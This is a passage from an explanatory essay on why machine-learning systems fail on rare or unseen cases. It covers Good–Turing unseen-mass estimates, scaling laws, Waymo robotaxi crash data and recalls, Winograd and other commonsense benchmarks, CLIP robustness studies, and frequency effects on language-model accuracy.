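Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of the two years of overestimates than press coverage of a bad flu season, which may have prompted healthy people to search but can't explain errors that lasted so long. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in early 2012 it began listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. The evidence is circumstantial, since Google never published the model's 45 search terms.

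AI researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it is used on. Billions more searches from before 2011 would not have prevented it, because the link between searching and being ill had changed.

But one week's error helped predict the next, so Google could have corrected the model regularly against new CDC figures. Combining Flu Trends with older CDC data and its own recent errors cut its average error by about half, while the CDC data alone cut it by about a third, so the searches did contain useful information. In their paper *Twitter* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, who had measured these errors, wrote that Flu Trends' problems were not inherent to big data. Their remedy of regular correction would have prevented most of the long run of overestimates, but it would have helped less in the first weeks after a sudden change,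 before the CDC's figures arrived.

### Three hundred million pictures

In 2017, Google researchers made the same argument for images. Gupta (2017) observed in *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that image-recognition networks had grown from 7 layers to 101 in a few years, while the available sets of labelled pictures had not kept pace. Chen Sun, Gupta and two colleagues therefore trained a 101-layer network on 300 million pictures from the web. Software had labelled the pictures, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

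The network did better on several standard tests after further training on each one. On a test of finding objects in photographs, it scored 37.4, compared with 34.3 for the same network trained first on the usual collection of about a million images. Across different amounts of data, performance rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures:

performance ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(number of pictures)

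Here *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. Going from 10 million pictures to 100 million brings the same gain as going from 1 million to 10 million, but takes ten times as many new pictures. Banko and Brill had found the same pattern with words, and researchers later found related patterns, called scaling laws, in neural language models.

The 300 million pictures were also spread unevenly over about 18,000 categories. More than two million showed flowers, but only 131 showed train conductors. Over 3,000 categories had fewer than 100 pictures each.

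## Why rare cases run out so slowly as data grows

Google's 300 million pictures included very few train conductors because common things take up most of any large collection. Ten times as many pictures from the same sources would have included about 1,300 of train conductors and more than 20 million of flowers. This unevenness follows a regular pattern, so it is possible to calculate how much data each further gain in coverage requires.

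### Zipf's law applied to coverage

Suppose someone sorts every case a system might meet into kinds and ranks the kinds from most to least common. If *p*(*r*) is the chance that the next case belongs to the kind with rank *r*, then under Zipf's law:

*p*(*r*) ∝ *r*^(−*a*)

The exponent *a* sets how quickly the frequencies fall. When *a* is 1, the tenth most common kind is a tenth as common as the first, and when *a* is 2, it is a hundredth as common. A smaller *a* means a longer tail, so rare kinds make up more of the total. For words in ordinary text, *a* is about 1, according to *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025). Similar patterns occur in ecology, economics and physics, although the law is only an approximation.

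### The chance that the next case is new

The unseen mass is the chance that the next case belongs to a kind that has not come up so far. If a kind has probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adding up over all kinds gives:

expected unseen mass after *n* cases = Σ *p*(*r*) × (1 − *p*(*r*))ⁿ

In practice nobody knows the probabilities, least of all those of kinds that have never appeared. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way round this in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Their estimate needs only the sample itself:

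estimated unseen mass = number of kinds seen exactly once / *n*

For example, if a help desk sorts 1,000 requests into 300 kinds, and 80 of those kinds have come up exactly once, the estimate is 80 / 1,000, or 8%. About one in twelve new requests will therefore be of a kind the desk has never handled. The estimate works because a request picked at random from the 1,000 has an 8% chance of being the only one of its kind, in which case it would have been new to a desk that had handled the other 999.

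Biologists use the unseen mass to decide how many more genomes to sequence, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) explains. The Good–Turing estimate is reliable for long-tailed data, such as data that follow Zipf's law. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) notes that the estimate can fail when frequencies drop much faster, for example when each kind is half as common as the one before. The estimate also gives only a total, so the help desk can't tell from the 8% whether the missing requests will be about printers or about a fire in the server room.

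### What it costs to halve the unseen mass

When *a* is greater than 1 and there is no limit to the number of kinds, a few steps show how fast the unseen mass falls:

1. In *n* cases, a kind with probability *p* comes up about *n* × *p* times. Kinds much more common than 1 in *n* have almost certainly appeared, and most kinds much rarer than that have not.
2. The boundary lies near the rank *R* at which *p*(*R*) is about 1/*n*. Since *p*(*R*) is proportional to *R*^(−*a*), *R* grows in proportion to *n*^(1/*a*).
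3. The unseen mass is roughly the total probability of all the kinds beyond rank *R*. Adding up *r*^(−*a*) from *R* onwards gives a total proportional to *R*^(−(*a*−1)).
4. Replacing *R* with *n*^(1/*a*) gives an unseen mass proportional to *n*^(−(*a*−1)/*a*).

Halving the unseen mass therefore takes 2^(*a*/(*a*−1)) times as much data. The last column of the table uses a more exact version of the formula, which Hutter derived with its constants in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021).

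| Exponent *a* | Data needed to halve the unseen mass | Data needed to cut it to a tenth | Unseen mass after a million cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 100 times | 0.09% |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 1.1% |
| 1.1 | about 2,000 times | 100 billion times | 34% |

With an exponent of 1.1, a third of new cases would still be of an unseen kind after a million cases, and reducing that share to a sixth would take about two billion cases.

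At an exponent of 1 or less, the probabilities of infinitely many kinds would add up to more than 100%, so the pattern has to stop somewhere. If the number of kinds is finite, the probability that the next case is of an unseen kind eventually falls much faster. With 1,000 equally common kinds, that probability is below 1% after 5,000 cases and halves with every 700 or so more.

### Learners that memorise

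Hutter, a researcher at DeepMind, wanted to explain scaling laws, in which the error of large neural networks falls as a power of the amount of data. The exponent is often smaller than ½, while standard theory for models with a fixed number of parameters predicts ½ or 1. He studied the simplest learner he could think of, which stores every labelled case, repeats the stored answer when that kind recurs, and fails on anything new. Its error rate equals the unseen mass. If the data follow Zipf's law with *a* between 1 and 2, the error falls with an exponent below ½, as it often does in large networks.

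Hutter called this model totally unrealistic as a description of a neural network, but believed it captured a true reason for the pattern. He did not know whether the exact relation between the two exponents would hold for other learners.

In this model, after training on *n* examples, most errors come from kinds of cases that each make up about one case in *n*. Doubling the data eliminates many of those errors, and then most errors come from kinds about half as common. The failure rate on cases the data doesn't cover, *b*, stays at 100% however large *n* gets. Hutter assumed this, so the model can't show that real systems behave this way.

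Real neural networks also memorise, even though they can do much more. Vitaly Feldman offered an explanation in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). He counts an example as memorised if the learner labels it correctly after training on it but probably would not have done so otherwise. In long-tailed data, an odd example may be a mistake, or it may be the only training example of a rare kind that will come up again, and the learner often can't tell which. If it ignored all such examples, it would fail on many rare kinds. Feldman showed that to get close to the lowest possible error, a learner may have to memorise labels that seem useless.

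His argument supports the advice of Halevy and colleagues to keep rare cases. Keeping them also means accepting some bad examples, because a network that memorises the rare pictures in Google's collection will memorise some of their wrong labels too.

### Where the calculation stops applying

Most learners do better than Hutter's because different kinds of case have things in common, as different streets did for the photo-editing program. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that even memorising rare examples can help a learner with new combinations of them. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) models shared structure mathematically, using data made of smaller parts whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. If learning one kind of case helps a system with others, *b* can fall,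 and the table is too pessimistic. Experiments are needed to show how far this happens, and large pretrained models still tend to be less accurate on things that were rare in their training data.

Sharing also raises the problem of what counts as a kind. A driverless car has probably covered roadworks within days if they are all one kind, but almost every site is new if each arrangement of cones, signs and lorries is its own kind. Hutter pointed out that the way a learner groups similar cases probably changes as its data grows, which his model leaves out. A poor grouping can also make the unseen mass look too small. If it puts two arrangements of cones that call for different responses in one kind, the second counts as seen once the first has appeared, even though the system will respond to it wrongly.

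The calculation also assumes that cases arrive at random, which is an inefficient way to find rare ones. If a situation makes up one case in a million, a million random cases still have a 37% chance of not including it. A developer who knows about the situation can search for examples, or stage them, with a tiny fraction of the effort. This only works for situations that somebody has thought of, which was also the limitation of hand-written rules.

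Finally, the calculation assumes that new requests come from the same distribution as old ones, but people who find that a system works well start using it for harder jobs, and companies expand into new places. The unseen mass can then rise suddenly, as it might when a help desk starts serving a hospital, and a Good–Turing estimate based on the old requests would not reflect the increase.

### Fewer failures, but many kinds of failure

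A system can fail much less often and still have many ways to fail. Suppose a driving system can't handle 10,000 rare situations, each of which comes up once in 100 million miles. Together they come up once every 10,000 miles. If engineers fix 9,000 of them, the system fails a tenth as often, once every 100,000 miles, but 1,000 kinds of failure remain. A fleet driving 10 million miles a month would then have about 100 failures a month, of about 95 different kinds.

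A passenger would be right to see a large improvement, but someone following the news would read about a new and strange failure several times a day and might reasonably call the system brittle. If the fleet then grew tenfold, failures would rise to a thousand a month with no change in the rate per mile.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

Driverless cars are a good example because their failures are rare and serious, and regulators publish reports of many of them. In 2016, after years of forecasts that such cars were close, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, estimated in *Driving to Safety* that proving them safe would take hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, and for some comparisons hundreds of billions.

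The lower figure follows from the same arithmetic as the unseen mass. Americans suffer roughly one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be:

(1 − 1/100,000,000)ⁿ

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have less than a 5% chance of driving about 300 million miles without a death. A developer would therefore need that many miles without a death to be 95% confident that its fleet was at least as safe as human drivers. Showing that it was slightly safer would take far longer, because there would have to be enough deaths to compare the rates. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years, so test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale.

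Simulation is one way to get more from each mile of driving. An engineer can take a crash that happens once in 100 million miles and simulate it thousands of times in an afternoon, varying the speeds and the weather. Waymo (2023), the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has described reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of how well its software avoids collisions. Developers can also search their fleets' recordings for particular events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and train on those. Both methods make rare cases a larger share of the data, but they cover only the events that developers build into the simulator or search for.

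### Robotaxis in 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They drove most of those miles as a taxi service, so most of the evidence came after release. Kalra and Paddock had expected this to be necessary.

Waymo compares its crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars were in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers. They were in 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The reduction varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, but they were in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169.

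The company chose the methods, but outside researchers reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American research institute funded by insurers, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Its study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, so other people's driving probably causes many of the remaining crashes. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports reductions ranging from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's cars crashed slightly more often than human drivers, but the sample was small.

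These are large improvements in the overall failure rate, but they are much weaker evidence of progress in unusual situations, partly because a car can make a serious mistake without hitting anything. Waymo's human benchmarks also leave out freeways, where some of the company's most persistent problems occurred.

Waymo described the first of these in a recall filing published by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways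 on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. A day later, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. None of the closed-lane incidents in the new recall caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have raised Waymo's injury rate.

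Roadworks are not rare, and Waymo's engineers had known about the problem since April. The difficulty seems to come from the variety of roadworks and from how the software weighs them against other dangers. Driving more miles provides more examples of roadworks, but won't necessarily correct how the software weighs them.

An empty Waymo car on a flooded road in April was a clearer case of a system that had the relevant information and still did the wrong thing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather in which faster roads were likely to flood. In the earlier formula, this raises *c*, the share of cases inside coverage, because the cars avoid some of the cases outside it. The precaution is sensible, but it works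 only for dangers the company can predict from a map or a weather forecast.

Other failures involved familiar situations with one detail changed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a car that followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, had its view of the officer briefly blocked, and was then in a collision. In other incidents, Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop for a school bus, as the law requires, but drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo issued a software fix in late 2025, but most of the violations that regulators are now examining happened after it.

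Every car runs much the same software, so a gap in one car's software is usually present in all of them. This is how seven cars could enter closed lanes on a single day. Shared software also makes repairs fast. Waymo's June update for roadworks took 13 days to reach every car able to drive without a human, faster than any programme could retrain human drivers. But the update did not prevent the incidents in October and November.

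## What pretraining on web data repaired

Google's n-gram models predicted a word by looking up counts for the few words before it. Large language models train on the same task, but use a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of a table of counts. These networks learned much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff had tried to write down. Similar training on captioned pictures made image recognition much less brittle, although much of the improvement depended on which kinds of pictures were in the training data.

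### Learning from the next word

Pretraining a language model repeats these steps over an enormous amount of text:

1. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The network takes the tokens so far and calculates a probability for every token that could come next.
3. The training program calculates the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if *p* was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%.
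4. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

Developers don't enter any facts, but a network needs some equivalent of facts to keep its loss low. For example, to give "fluids" a high probability in the sentence "Untreated cholera kills mainly through loss of fluids," the network needs some equivalent of the fact MYCIN lacked. Predicting other sentences requires grammar, spelling or a little arithmetic.

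Prediction also partly overcomes reporting bias, because a network can learn from what people don't write. People often write that a child caught measles and almost never that a Chevrolet did, so the network will rate the child as more likely. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that such systems contain common sense only to the extent that training extracts it from text.

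An engineer can find an assertion in Cyc, read it and correct it. But training spreads what a network learns over many parameters that also serve other purposes, so nobody can simply list its facts or look up whether one is missing.

Neural language models are less brittle than models based on word counts. A table of counts treats "wheelbarrow" and "handcart" as unrelated, but a neural network gives them similar vectors, so sentences about wheelbarrows also improve its predictions about handcarts. It can also give a sensible probability to a phrase that never occurred in training. A network uses much more of the preceding text, too. After "The keys to the old wooden cabinet", it can use "keys" to predict "are". A model that counts five-word sequences can't, because it uses only the previous four words.

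### What a lower loss promises

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) described how the loss falls as a power of a network's size and training time. DeepMind researchers then fitted a formula for size and data in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) gives the fitted constants as *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a network with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text:

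L = 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A network that gave every correct token a probability of about 14% would have this loss. Ten times as much text would lower the loss to 1.86, equivalent to a probability of about 16%. Halving the last term takes about 12 times as much text, so further gains require much more data, as they did for the learners that only memorise.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computing between network size and text. With these constants, the best use of ten times as much computing is to train a network about 2.8 times as large on about 3.5 times as much text. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) still uses this formula. The formula assumes that all the text is new, and researchers have since fitted another version for text repeated during training.

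Developers can fit the constants on small networks and predict the loss of a large one before training it. But the loss is an average over text similar to the training text, so a serious gap in the network's knowledge or skill may hardly affect it. If one kind of fact decides one token in a million, and better training raises the network's probability for those tokens from 0.1% to 90%, the average loss falls by only about 0.000007. A much larger fall could come entirely from better prediction of common words. A lower loss is good evidence of better prediction overall, but weak evidence about any particular skill or about *b*, the failure rate beyond coverage.

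### The argument for relying on scale

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for this approach in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computing power eventually win by a large margin. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they try to improve results by building in their own knowledge of the subject. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and general methods overtake those with built-in knowledge.

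Sutton also argued that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so he wanted researchers to stop building in simple theories of things like space and objects, and to build only the methods that can discover such content. Cyc's team had spent years writing small theories of this kind.

Pretraining only partly fits his argument. The learning method has almost no built-in knowledge of space or objects, as he wanted, but it learns from text written by people, which contains a great deal about both. Pretraining therefore still depends on human knowledge, though nobody has to choose the facts and translate them into logic.

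The scaling hypothesis goes further, holding that networks of roughly the same design will keep gaining abilities as developers add parameters, data and computing power, without a separate solution for each ability. The formula for loss only partly supports this, because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. Supporters needed results on tasks that people had thought would require common sense.

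### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Lenat had used the sentence about police and demonstrators to argue that a program needs common sense before it can learn by reading. His sentence is a variant of one in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such sentences, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Its most famous example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The word "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase.

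The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the nearest noun, or follows any other rule that ignores the changed word, will average 50%. Levesque also ruled out pairs with obvious shortcuts. In a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, a program needs to know only that pills can't be pregnant. If the sentence is about a racing car that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, the program can choose the car just because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

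Good sentence pairs were hard to write. Ernest Davis, the New York University computer scientist who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. The standard set has 273 sentences. People score about 92% or better in most studies of these and similar sentences.

Programs did badly at first. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on 60 similar problems, taken mostly from books. Most entrants had supplied the knowledge needed for the published examples, and their systems did no better than chance on new ones. The history by Kocijan and colleagues includes these later results on the standard set:

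| Year | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rule-based program that searched for relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language models built for the task | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, without further training | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, with further training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, with further training on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without further training | 88.3% |

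WinoGrande contains about 44,000 similar sentences written by paid crowd workers. GPT-3's result is the most informative because the model came close to human performance without further training on such sentences.

One of the older systems solved 84.2% of a slightly larger set by logical reasoning when people analysed the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand. When a program analysed the sentences instead, the system solved fewer than half. Its reasoning was good enough, but it depended on people to prepare its input, and pretraining removed most of that work.

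### Why its creators were disappointed

Davis and Levesque had expected any program that could pass the test to have a good deal of common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever ways to solve this one kind of problem without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, concluded that Hofstadter was right. They thought their mistake had been to assume that programs must resolve pronouns the way people do.

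Researchers found shortcuts in 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees, so a program could pick the right answer from that association alone. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed on the rest would average only 57%, so these shortcuts can't explain scores near 90%.

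Other researchers found that scores dropped significantly when they scored answers more strictly and corrected for shortcuts and for knowledge leaking in from the training data. Their study covered systems that had been trained further on such problems, so it doesn't settle how GPT-3 solved them.

Davis and his co-authors also objected to commonsense benchmarks in general. Most consist of many small questions of one type, and developers often train and test on questions from the same collection. A model may then use a fact only in the form the test requires. Resolving a pronoun correctly in a sentence about a large object that won't fit in a small container doesn't show that a model can apply the same fact to packing a van or pouring milk into a bottle. The Winograd sentences also left out most of everyday life, including farming, knitting and nearly all reasoning about what one person believes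 about another's beliefs.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark but don't show the reasoning behind them. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick out the correct explanation for it. Davis had collected 157 commonsense benchmarks by then, and almost none allowed free-form answers. These are good reasons not to treat a high score as proof of general common sense, but weaker reasons to think the models had little of it. Those models are also now several generations old.

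### Commonsense tests in 2025 and 2026

By March 2026, according to *BrainBench* (2026), the best models were close to human performance on most standard commonsense benchmarks. Several of those benchmarks were poor tests. In HellaSwag, a model must choose which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday activity. An early language model wrote the wrong endings. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues used a newer model to check all 10,042 public questions and found absurd wrong options in 85% of them, including one that recommended car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

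They then removed the descriptions and left only the endings. About 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. One model with 32 billion parameters fell from 84% correct to 62%, still far above the 25% it would get by guessing. The descriptions helped, but a model could answer much of the test correctly by recognising badly written endings.

Better questions don't necessarily solve the problem. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that rewording WinoGrande's sentences lowered models' scores, and memorisation of the originals apparently wasn't the cause. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compared 23 models on four benchmarks, revised versions of them, and eight other tasks that need common sense. Benchmark scores helped predict how well a model would keep track of people's false beliefs or detect physically impossible stories, but not how well it would judge emotions or sarcasm.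 Scores on the revised versions were no better at predicting performance. The models were older open-weight ones, so the results are stronger evidence about the tests than about what the best models can do.

Much stronger models had trouble with a question about washing a car. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 this 20 times in February 2026 (*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*), and it recommended walking every time. When the instructions told the model to set out the situation and the task before answering, it correctly recommended driving 85% of the time. Adding details such as the car's model and where it was parked raised the score to only 30%.

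The model evidently contained the knowledge that a car has to be at the car wash, since it used that knowledge once its instructions were changed. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes similar mistakes by Gemini and DeepSeek to the prominence of the short distance in the question. MYCIN had a comparable problem with its rule that men are not pregnant. In both cases the system had the relevant fact but failed to use it, so adding facts would not have been the obvious repair.

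The newest models do better on trick questions like these. SimpleBench has more than 200 of them, and nine people who took the test averaged 83.7%. Claude Fable scored 81.9%, and the benchmark's website has since crossed out its statement that people beat every model.

Reliability is still a problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, grouped in families of four closely related ones. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related questions. Much of this drop is expected, because a model that errs at random on 3% of questions gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. Each of the five could also solve every family at least some of the time. Their failures look more like occasional slips than missing knowledge,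 but a user still can't tell in advance which answer will be wrong.

### CLIP and unfamiliar pictures

Image recognition allows a more direct test of wider coverage, because researchers can remove one kind of picture from the training data and measure the effect. For years they trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and accuracy dropped sharply when they tested the networks on sketches, paintings or objects photographed from odd angles.

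A network with a higher ImageNet score usually does better on the unfamiliar pictures too, so a higher score on sketches may reflect only better recognition in general. Effective robustness corrects for this:

effective robustness = accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures − accuracy expected from an ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet score

For example, most ImageNet networks lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected to match the original. A network that scores 75% on ImageNet should therefore score about 63% on ImageNetV2. If it scored 69% instead, its effective robustness would be 6 points.

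OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, lost only about 6 points on that test. It had trained on 400 million web pictures and the text that accompanied them. Training moves the vector for each picture closer to the vector for its own text and away from the vectors for other texts. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no ImageNet labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on unfamiliar pictures by up to 75%.

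CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, separated the possible causes:

- **Learning from text.** They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained CLIP-style networks on them. These were no more robust than ordinary networks trained on the same pictures.
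- **The training method.** Other networks that learned by comparing pairs, but used only ImageNet pictures, gained little or no robustness.
- **The phrases used for classification.** Changing them affected accuracy, but did not produce CLIP's robustness.
- **The amount of data.** Earlier studies had found that a random part of a training set gives lower accuracy but the same effective robustness.
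- **The kinds of picture.** They trained a network on 15 million varied web pictures without captions, then used simple word matching to give some of them labels. Its robustness was close to that of a CLIP network trained on the same pictures with their captions.

They concluded that the variety of the training pictures explained almost all of the improvement. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) agrees that CLIP networks trained on broad web data are robust and those trained on captioned ImageNet pictures are not. But *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than standard networks when the changes were artificial.

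### Removing pictures from the training data

Varied training data might have taught CLIP to recognise objects in styles absent from that data, or the data might simply have included plenty of sketches, making them familiar. A group in Tübingen tested these explanations in two experiments, using a public collection of captioned web pictures.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first removed near-duplicates of the test sketches from the web training data. For each sketch, they removed every web picture that resembled it more closely than any ImageNet picture did, about 8.3 million of 201 million pictures in total. A network retrained on the rest still scored 44.8% on the sketches, while a network trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet score would be expected to reach about 14%.

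However, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures remained in the training data after they had removed near-duplicates for six test sets. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand, trained software to recognise photographs, and kept only the 57 million pictures it classed as photographs with high confidence. They then trained one network on these and another on a random 57 million from the whole collection.

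| | Near-duplicates removed (2023) | Whole styles removed (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures left for training | about 193 million | 57 million |
| Test | Sketches | Sketches, paintings, clip art and similar |
| Accuracy of the comparison network | 50.2% | 39.6% |
| Accuracy after removal | 44.8% | 17.8% |

The two columns use different tests and amounts of data, so the size of the drop is more informative than the scores. In the second experiment, the network trained only on photographs did slightly better on photographs than the other network, so it was not simply a worse network. When the group replaced 13 million of the training photographs with drawings and similar pictures, the score on those styles rose from 17.8% to 40.8%.

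Both results make sense if CLIP is good at combining familiar things. In the first experiment, the network could still learn what dogs look like from photographs and how drawings work from drawings of cats, which was probably enough for it to recognise many drawings of dogs. In the second, it had hardly any drawings to learn from, and its advantage over ImageNet networks mostly disappeared.

Wider coverage therefore improved *b* for new combinations of a known object and a known style, but improved it much less for a style that was almost entirely missing from the training data. Most of CLIP's success with drawings came from having drawings in its training data, which raises *c* in the earlier formula.

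Training on photographs still helped a little with drawings. A score of 17.8% is far better than guessing, because the tests have hundreds of categories, and networks trained on more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy. The relative loss from removing whole styles was about the same with 4 million pictures as with 57 million, which suggests that larger collections of photographs would not have closed the gap. This remains an extrapolation, because none of the work described here repeated the experiment at the scale of the largest current models.

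The best models still make most of their simple mistakes on pictures. In the November 2026 tests by Kelly and colleagues, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. One question was how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. Mugs and steam are common in web pictures, so gaps in the training data don't obviously explain mistakes like this.

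## Where pretrained models still fail on what is rare

If a model's abilities come from what its training data covers, it should do worse on things that data rarely mentions. Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups tested this by estimating how often a number, fact, object or task occurred in training data and comparing the counts with models' accuracy. They found a strong relationship between frequency and accuracy in nearly every case. The models they tested are now old, and other work suggests that reasoning depends less on having seen the particular case before than factual recall does.

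### Common and rare numbers

A person who can multiply 24 by 18 can also multiply 23 by 18. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested whether this was true of three language models, the largest with 6 billion parameters. EleutherAI, the research group that built the models, had published their training text, so anyone could count how often each number appeared in it.

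Razeghi and colleagues asked 5,000 questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", usually after showing the model a few worked examples. The first number was always below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. They then compared common first numbers with rare ones:

performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two worked examples, the largest model got 35.9% of multiplication problems right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. For addition, it got 88.2% right, and the gap was 16.8 points. Accuracy on problems with 24 and problems with 23 differed by more than 20 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the training text, so a lack of exposure to them doesn't explain the errors.

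In another test, the group replaced "plus" with the symbol # and left the model to work out the operation from the examples. Going from 2 examples to 16 raised its accuracy from 7.8% to 26.2%, but the gap between common and rare numbers grew from 18.1 points to 38.5, so most of the improvement was on common numbers. The gap was very small when the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

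Common numbers also tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. The gap for multiplication therefore probably overstates the effect of frequency. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to change the training text and retrain the model.

### Facts that few documents mention

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment with facts. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", their software counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks. The counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 matching documents they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it.

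BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had around 10 relevant documents in its training data, and over 55% of those that had around 10,000. The questions with fewer documents were probably not harder, since people given the relevant text for a similar set of questions did best on those with the fewest relevant documents.

The group then took 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted all their relevant documents (about 30% of the training text), and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. This model did much worse than the original on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. Both models did badly on questions that had only a few. This is good evidence that frequency causes the difference, at least for facts.

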